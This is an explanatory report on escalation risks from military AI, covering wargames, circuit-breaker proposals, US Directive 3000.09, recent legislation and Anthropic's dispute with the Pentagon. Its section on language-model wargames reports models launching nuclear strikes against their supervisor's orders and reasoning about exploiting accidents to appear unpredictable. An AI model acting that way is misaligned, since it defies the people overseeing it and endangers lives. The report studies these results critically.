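RAND, an American research organisation, studied the problem in a wargame with human players for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It involved the United States, Japan, South Korea and China, and was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in its region. The militaries in the game had AI and autonomous systems, whose autonomy settings the players could change.

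The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. Players also used the settings that determined who approved an attack to signal resolve. A driver in a game of chicken does something similar by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. An opponent may give way more readily to a threat if the person making it can no longer back down. Michael Horowitz and other researchers have found in experiments that nuclear threats backed by automation may be more credible for this reason. If leaders think the same way, they may take people out of the loop when a crisis is most dangerous.

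RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. Suppose a frigate captain turns away and switches off the ship's fire-control radar to calm a confrontation. A person on the other side would probably understand, but a drone's software would treat the turn as a change of course unless a programmer had anticipated the gesture. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which has discussed the RAND game, writes that planners must now consider machines deterring people and machines deterring each other. A threat can deter a weapon only if someone has written a rule that makes the weapon hold back.

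A single game is very weak evidence of how often escalation would happen. If researchers see escalation in one game out of one, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 per cent to 100 per cent. Even that range assumes that the game resembled a real crisis, although the players know that nobody will die. The organisers of a wargame also decide how its imaginary machines behave. If they rule that a drone on its most autonomous setting returns fire at once, some of the escalation results from that ruling.

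RAND called its study exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios. Wong values games because they bring out the different perceptions people can have. That helps researchers find dangers, but games are a poor way to measure them. The players' use of autonomy as a signal is probably the more useful finding, because it came from what people chose to do and the report's readers might not have thought of it.

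CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games with a stronger design, held in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers randomly varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI, so differences between groups can be attributed to that knowledge. But the games tested how people respond to a rival that uses AI, not how two automated forces respond to each other.

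### Language models as heads of state

Researchers can run more games if language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, replace the human players. Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model made decisions for an imaginary nation and could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, with some sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

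These studies did not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded.

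Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran longer games himself. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and picked an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

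The models picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale the models did not see, with 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached the higher levels.

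| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

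Payne also built accidents into the game. The computer sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had the accident knew. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less escalatory action and an accident raised it to that level. This is the part of the study most relevant to unintended escalation, because the opponent mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. Some models then reasoned that they could exploit their own accidents to look dangerously unpredictable.

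The results also depended on the pairing, as they did with the booksellers. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. But GPT-5.2 escalated much further in scenarios with a deadline, where the median of its highest scores rose from 175 to 900. The deadline was a fixed last turn, after which a loss was permanent. It did not limit thinking time, so the result does not show what happens when a decision has to be made in seconds.

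The high rate of nuclear use should not be read as a forecast, because the scenarios rewarded winning, one of the two leaders was designed to be risk-tolerant, and accidents could only escalate the conflict. Payne ran only six games for each pair of models and had no human players in the same game for comparison. He also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

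Even a perfect study of this kind would provide little evidence about a drone's targeting software. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly 2,400 per turn, on credibility, reputation and the opponent's intentions. The software in a drone that hunts for trucks only classifies the objects in an image, and cannot choose a blockade or a nuclear threat. If two groups of such drones escalated, the causes would be their recognition errors and their rules for returning fire, neither of which the language-model games simulated.

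The games are better evidence about AI that advises commanders. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have built command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks, and that some have partnered with leading AI companies. A model that tends to recommend the more aggressive option could influence a tired officer, even if the officer still approves every strike.

### Reasons to expect less escalation

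Losing a machine may provoke a government less than losing people. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have found it much harder to do nothing. This is a single case, and Trump may have had other reasons as well.

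RAND's finding that crewed systems may be better for deterrence fits the same idea. A ship with 300 sailors on board shows commitment partly because an attack on it would be hard to ignore. An attack on an uncrewed ship is easier to ignore, which makes the ship less threatening and less provocative. However, the players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a reduced commitment to an ally's security.

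Using drones could also lead to more incidents, because commanders may send them where they would not risk a pilot and the other side may shoot them down more readily. If drones halved the chance that an incident escalated but tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk would rise by half. The comparison also applies only to what happens to the drone. If an autonomous weapon sinks a crewed frigate by mistake, the dead sailors matter as much as if a person had fired.

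Governments have also chosen not to go to war over worse mistakes, including the Corfu Channel explosions and the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. In both cases the attack ended at once, and officials had days or months to respond. These cases suggest that a single unintended engagement need not lead to war, but they are much weaker evidence about a series of engagements a few seconds apart.

### What a military circuit breaker would need

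A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts automated action when the action passes set limits, so that people can decide what happens next. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes borrowing the idea from the stock-market rules that followed the 2010 crash. Scharre also supports the idea and considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

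Either side can break an escalation loop, so stopping one doesn't require control of both. If profnath had refused to charge more than $200, the price of the fly book would have stopped rising, whatever bordeebook's program did. In the same way, a navy can limit its own return fire without the enemy's consent. If its weapons automatically fire one missile for every two they receive, the exchange grows only if the enemy fires more than two for each one it receives. If they fire none without approval, there is no automatic loop. The drawback is that the navy may take hits without replying at once.

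A limit on the rate of attack should be a fixed number. The mutual fund's program limited its selling to 9 per cent of everyone else's trading, so it could sell faster when the market was most frantic. A group of drones could be permitted to attack three launchers in any half-hour, however many missiles the enemy fired, and would need a new order to attack more.

Applying such a limit to missile defence would be dangerous, because an enemy could use up the allowance with cheap decoys and then send real missiles. Guns like Phalanx should keep firing at incoming missiles while the breaker stops attacks on ships, aircraft and launchers. This exemption is fairly safe, provided the guns can tell missiles from aircraft, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

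An area limit would keep a local clash from spreading by preventing weapons from pursuing targets outside a set zone or firing at launchers beyond it, even launchers that had fired first. The circuit breaker also has to cover every automated weapon that might react to the same events. In 2010, other markets kept falling while one was paused, and a fleet's aircraft could similarly go on attacking after its surface drones stopped. Coordinating the weapons requires communication, which an enemy may jam. Each weapon therefore needs its own counter and limits, and should hold fire if it cannot receive data on what the rest of the force has done. That rule conflicts with the purpose of weapons built to work without a communication link. A military that wants both this safeguard and weapons that can operate without a link will have to accept a smaller allowance for weapons that are out of contact.

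A default to hold fire in unexpected situations is the most difficult part, because engineers have to define "unexpected" in terms that software can measure. Possible triggers include far more targets than planners predicted, two sensors that disagree, a failed friend-or-foe system or a position estimate that has become too uncertain. These would catch many faults, but not an error that looks normal. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down matched the stored criteria for a missile, so a rule to stop for unfamiliar objects might not have saved it. Fixed limits on rate and area still work in such cases, since they don't depend on the software detecting its own error.

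Each weapon also needs its own definition of holding fire. A gun can keep tracking targets without firing, much as traders could enter orders during the five-second pause without any being executed. A loitering munition can hold only until its fuel runs low, and then it needs the same kind of instructions as a drone that has found no target.

The pause then has to be long enough for people to use it. Five seconds was enough for an auction among computers, but an officer who has to contact a ship, look at the recordings and perhaps call the other side's headquarters needs at least several minutes. Automatic attacks should resume only on an explicit order from a named commander, not as a side effect of an order to get ready, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18.

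An enemy who knows the limits could exploit them, for example by attacking with just enough force to avoid triggering a response. GPT-5.2's opponents did something similar in Payne's games when they learned that it would hold back. Keeping the exact limits secret reduces this danger, but then the other side cannot tell whether a system has paused or is reloading. Two states could agree on a signal for a pause, but either could install its own breaker without waiting for an agreement.

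Testing each weapon separately would miss the escalation between systems that the breaker is meant to stop. RAND recommended evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and of how commanders plan to use them. A military could do part of this cheaply by simulating its weapons' rules against many possible enemy rules, including a copy of its own, and starting each run with a single mistaken shot. A test like this would have exposed the problem with the booksellers' programs within a few simulated weeks. The military would not know the enemy's real rules, but it could find out which combinations escalate out of control and lower its own limits until most of them no longer do.

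## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The US military already requires some of the limits that a circuit breaker would need. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023, an autonomous weapon system must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask an operator. The directive sets the conditions under which the armed forces may develop and use weapons that attack without anyone's approval, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

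### The belief that a person must approve each attack

Many people, including officers whose work it governs, think the directive requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen, gives two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the military lacked "the authority to have a human out of the loop". General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said that a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human, and thought this was in line with policy.

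Allen replied that Pelini was "simply wrong" and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. Pelini's mistake was awkward because defence against incoming drones is among the uses for which the directive makes autonomy easiest. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also states that the directive requires human judgment but not a human in the loop. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then work by itself. A Defense Department official still described the directive as a human-in-the-loop rule in June 2026.

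Supporters and critics of the directive agree that it is permissive. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it was "not a policy of self-restraint", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks.

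### What the directive requires of every weapon

The directive's main requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. Leaving the term undefined is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different kinds of supervision, but it also makes it hard to show that any particular design violates the requirement.

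The other requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) are more concrete. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it;
- complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended, and otherwise end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing;
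- be robust enough to keep both the probability and the consequences of failure low.

The U.S. Department of Defense mentioned only time in the 2012 version and added area in 2023. Neither version sets a maximum time or area. A drone that searches 2,500 square kilometres for eight hours complies with this rule if its commander intended that search. The rule keeps the weapon within the commander's plan, but only the law of war and the orders the commander has received limit the plan.

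The rule is an incomplete circuit breaker because it applies to each weapon separately and doesn't limit how many attacks a whole force makes. It also works only if the weapon can detect that it has exceeded its limits, which a drone cannot do if it can't determine its position.

The 2012 version said that testing would "ensure" these results, whereas the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more honest, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive also explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while achieving the mission, not getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking.

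Testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and retest after software changes to check that safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such controls might have helped in April 2003, when a US officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire.

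### Two senior reviews

Most new autonomous weapon systems also need unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
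| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Limits and bystanders | The weapon should stay within the intended time and area, and its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target | Someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can correct its behaviour quickly |
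| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The two reviews have seven checks each, 14 in all, up from 11 in the 2012 version. The 2023 revision also created a working group that advises project offices on whether a weapon needs review. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the old version it was unclear whom to approach or how to start. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to give project managers "a green light".

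The reviews do not cover early research, including laboratory work and field experiments. But the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is still a prototype. A commander who sent an experimental drone on ordinary combat missions would probably be fielding it.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not apply at all to mines or cyber weapons. Four further groups of weapons have to meet its general standards but don't need the senior reviews:

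- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they target equipment rather than people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships, also only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

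The exemption for weapons that defend crewed ships and bases follows from the argument from speed, and covers systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Qualifying for it is not evidence that a weapon is safe, since the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 would probably have qualified. "Equipment" includes vehicles with people inside, so an exempt weapon may fire at a crewed aircraft or tank.

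The 2023 revision added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover a great deal. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no senior official had reviewed the weapon.

The revision also let a supervisor protect a base or ship remotely over a network. Breaking Defense concludes that a weapon supervised this way may still fire if the network fails and nobody on site is supervising it. The directive does not expressly say so, and it defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, even when the system fails. If losing the network leaves nobody able to stop the weapon, it arguably no longer fits the exemption. The Pentagon could settle this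 by adding a sentence to the next revision.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver does not remove the general requirements for testing and human judgment. In the 2012 version, it also could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version omits that exception, although a separate provision still requires lawyers to review weapons that the military buys or modifies.

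Congress now requires the Pentagon to report these waivers but has not limited them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that under the defence act for fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, describing the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. A weapon could have been in combat for weeks by the time the committees are notified. They also point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

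### A hypothetical drone goes through the process

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition to hunt mobile rocket launchers. In the first version, an operator watches video from the drone and picks each launcher. Terminal guidance then steers the drone into it. This version is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

When an enemy starts jamming the link, the project office proposes new software. If the drone loses contact, it will search a 10 by 10 kilometre square for up to 40 minutes and attack the first launcher it recognises. The airframe, camera and warhead stay the same, but the drone now has an autonomous mode. The exemptions for defence don't apply, because the drone searches for targets and nobody supervises it once the link fails. The working group would tell the office that it needs both reviews.

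At the first review, the three officials ask how the drone will determine whether it is still inside the square if the enemy jams satellite navigation. The office replies that the drone will compare the ground with stored images and abort if its position is uncertain by more than 200 metres. The officials also ask what happens when the 40 minutes run out, and how the software will tell a launcher from a crane truck. If they accept the answers, formal development begins.

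The second review depends largely on the tests. Suppose the drone flies past 300 civilian trucks in trials and attacks none. A drone that misidentified 1 per cent of trucks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving that result. On a mission where it passed 50 civilian trucks, such a drone would have about a 40 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher. Testers would need about 30,000 passes without a mistake to rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The directive sets no figure, so the officials have to decide whether 300 passes are enough. They could reasonably approve the drone for roads that civilians have abandoned and refuse it for a busy highway.

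The approval covers only the use that the officials examined. If the Army later wanted the drone to attack fuel trucks, or to search near a city, it would need two new reviews. It is less clear whether retraining the software on new pictures of the same launchers would require them, because the directive requires new reviews only when changes to the algorithms are substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Allen had suggested that officials approve the retraining process in advance, so that routine updates would not require new reviews.

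If war broke out before testers had finished, the deputy secretary could waive the second review. The general testing requirement would still apply, but the officials would then never formally consider whether 300 passes were enough.

### Has any weapon gone through the reviews?

In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the military had even attempted the review, and took this as proof of how demanding it was. It could also be because the autonomous weapons already in service were mostly defensive and exempt, and the most advanced new projects were still experiments. Breaking Defense noted that some programmes might also have received waivers.

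Since 2023, the Pentagon has refused to say whether any specific weapon has gone through the reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that a spokesperson twice declined to say. In August 2023, a senior defence official told the outlet, "We have started that process", but added that the subject was classified. The official may have meant that a particular weapon was under review, or only that the new procedures were in use.

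Congress may know more than the public. Basumallik and colleagues write that the Pentagon must report to its defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved or deployed, including those that received waivers. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive autonomous weapons, but also no official statement that it hadn't. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped or changed a weapon.

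### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review of the directive every year after that.

As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive is the latest public version, and there are no reports that the Pentagon has issued an update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a new version and not published it. Even if the new version is not public, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 would require the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of the change.

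Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, had warned that 90 days would be enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he told Breaking Defense in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum and thought updating the directive as technology develops was sensible. NOTUS reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would move too fast.

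The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires the military's AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people must be able to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to correct it when necessary. A drone that has lost its link does not meet this requirement during the flight, because nobody can monitor or correct it. It could meet the requirement if monitoring and correction can happen after the flight, when people study the results and correct the software before the next launch. Under that reading, the requirement would help improve a fleet of drones, but it would not ensure that anyone could stop a drone that is about to hit the wrong truck.

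The update must be consistent with this policy, so the Pentagon will have to choose an interpretation or leave the question open. A clear answer would matter more than most changes to the definitions, because jamming is the main reason for letting offensive drones choose their own targets.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update was overdue, the Pentagon reorganised the forces that would use these weapons. Its Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced it in late 2025. In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who would answer directly to senior leadership.

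On 30 September Hegseth announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare it. The team's leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth wants the command to both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt them quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army, Navy and other services will each set up a component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

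Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets the deadlines in the table, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's legal powers |
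| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a separate budget for the command. The best available indication is the funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started with $225 million, according to CSIS. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much. Congress has not approved the request, and it is unclear how much of the money the new command would control.

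The mission statement in the memo refers to "unmanned capabilities", which include remotely piloted drones, so the command's weapons will not necessarily choose their own targets, as its name suggests. The most important change for the directive is that one organisation would both buy these weapons and fight with them. The 2023 version requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review, but it does not mention the new command, which did not exist then. If the new command gets its own power to buy weapons, the next version should give it the same duty.

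### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In its 2026 paper on defining autonomy, CSIS argues that the directive still focuses too much on the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, while the more important decisions are moving to command software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if that agent is software that commands other weapons.

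Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator, defined as a person, has selected its target. Suppose a program controls 200 drones, each of which attacks only the target the program assigns it. A project office could describe every drone as semi-autonomous because it does not choose its own target. But if no person selects the targets, the program and the drones together select and attack them by themselves. The current text leaves room to dispute whether the combination counts as one weapon system, a doubt that CSIS's definition would remove.

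CSIS goes too far when it says that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". Programs that translate intercepted messages or schedule fuel deliveries could lead to a kill. If each needed two reviews by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, those officials would have no time for other work or would start approving programs without reading about them. CSIS's narrower test, whether software can select and engage targets without a person, is much better.

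Just Security argues for updating the directive rather than overhauling it. It calls on the Pentagon to specify how precisely an operator must identify a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon, because the swarm in its hypothetical example might have to search for tanks that have scattered since they were last seen. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 20 square kilometres. The Pentagon could therefore require a recent sighting and set the permitted delay according to the target's speed and the amount of other traffic nearby.

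The two proposals overlap. Just Security also expects autonomy to spread from individual weapons to networks, and asks the Pentagon to explain where software agents that plan attacks fit in. An update could include both changes and keep the current definition.

### The bills for fiscal year 2027

A directive is easier to change than a law, because the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting many of its requirements into the annual defence authorisation act and adding others. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. Its draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to Liang, whose account lists these safeguards:

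| Safeguard | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Human operators can supervise the system and receive enough data to monitor it |
| Intervention | There is a way to intervene or end an attack |
| Fail-safe | Fail-safe mechanisms enable manual control |
| Records | The system keeps the data and logic behind its selection of targets |
| Independent testing | The Pentagon's operational test office checks that systems work in realistic conditions |
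| Incident repository | The Pentagon collects data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The bill would also write the existing review process into law, and would ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

The incident repository may be the most valuable addition. It would record near misses, in which a crew stopped an attack just in time. Militaries rarely count these. If 20 crews had each seen software label a friendly aircraft as a missile and had held fire, a repository would show the pattern before anyone died. It would have been useful before 2003, because tests had shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks but crews had not learned this in training. It would work only if crews could report near misses without fear of punishment.

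Keeping records is harder for a weapon that destroys itself. A loitering munition would have to transmit its data before impact or carry a memory unit that survives the explosion. Without a communications link, only the second option works, and someone has to recover the unit from enemy territory. Independent testing faces a funding problem. The bill would give the operational test office more work, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

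Basumallik and colleagues note that the bill does not mention the existing waiver, which leaves it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. They also suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years so that Congress would have to revisit it. That would address the concern of Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, who told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months.

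The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Unlike the Senate text, it would not itself require that anyone be able to stop the weapon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. These procedures would help investigators establish who was responsible for an unlawful attack.

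Negotiators announced a joint text on 8 December 2026, but it was not yet law on that date, and it is unconfirmed which of the Senate's safeguards the text includes.

### Can manual control work without a link?

The Senate's fail-safe requirement is difficult to apply to a drone that has lost contact, because an operator cannot take manual control of a drone that receives no commands. The drone can end its mission by itself, for example by crashing in an empty field when its time runs out. This fail-safe is not manual control, but it satisfies the directive, which allows a weapon to end the attack instead of asking an operator.

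One solution is to let the drone attack only if it has received a signal to continue within the past five minutes. The operator would then keep real control, because the drone could not attack once the signals stopped. But an enemy could also stop every drone by jamming the signal, which would defeat the designers' purpose in removing the human.

The opposite arrangement lets the drone continue unless it receives an order to stop. Such an order is much harder to jam than video. A video feed might carry 2 million bits a second, whereas a stop order of 100 bits sent over 10 seconds needs 10 bits a second. With the same transmitter power, each bit of the order carries 200,000 times as much energy, so in principle a jammer needs about that many times the power to block it. Hills or distance could still block the signal, and the order would need a secret code to stop the enemy from faking it.

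A stop order is useful when the operator has information that the drone lacks, such as news of a ceasefire or of friendly troops arriving in the search area. It is much less useful against a recognition error. Without video, the operator doesn't know that the drone is diving at a crane truck, so has no reason to send the order.

If Congress means that an operator must always be able to take over, its rule would exclude weapons designed to attack without any link. If preset limits are enough, it should call them limits, not manual control. The 2012 directive was more precise about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If they lost communications, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version dropped that rule, although a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would still need the senior reviews. Senator Schiff's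 bill would restore almost the same rule and apply it to unmanned platforms generally. It would allow terminal guidance to finish an attack that a pilot had begun, but the hypothetical launcher-hunting drone would have to stop hunting as soon as it lost contact.

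## Anthropic's refusal to allow use in fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to bar the US military by contract from using its large language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare, a limit that American law and Pentagon policy do not impose. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms also barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop both limits. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to national security.

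### The demand for "any lawful use"

The two limits caused little trouble at first, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic's restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

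On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by ordering the department, in an AI strategy memo, to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). That wording restricts little, since no general American law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Liang took the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

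Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

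The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

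### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. He said the Department of War had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve reliability. He also objected to mass domestic surveillance, which he considered incompatible with democratic values however well the software worked.

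Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. His definition is narrower than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes guns that a supervisor can stop. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", is vaguer, and it is unclear whether it would cover a supervised missile battery in automatic mode.

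The reliability argument is that language models can give answers that depart from what their developers intended or that repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that this is more dangerous when the models act with little supervision. A model that picks the right target 99 per cent of the time would pick about ten wrong ones over 1,000 attacks. Because every copy of the model has the same flaws, all ten might be the same kind of building.

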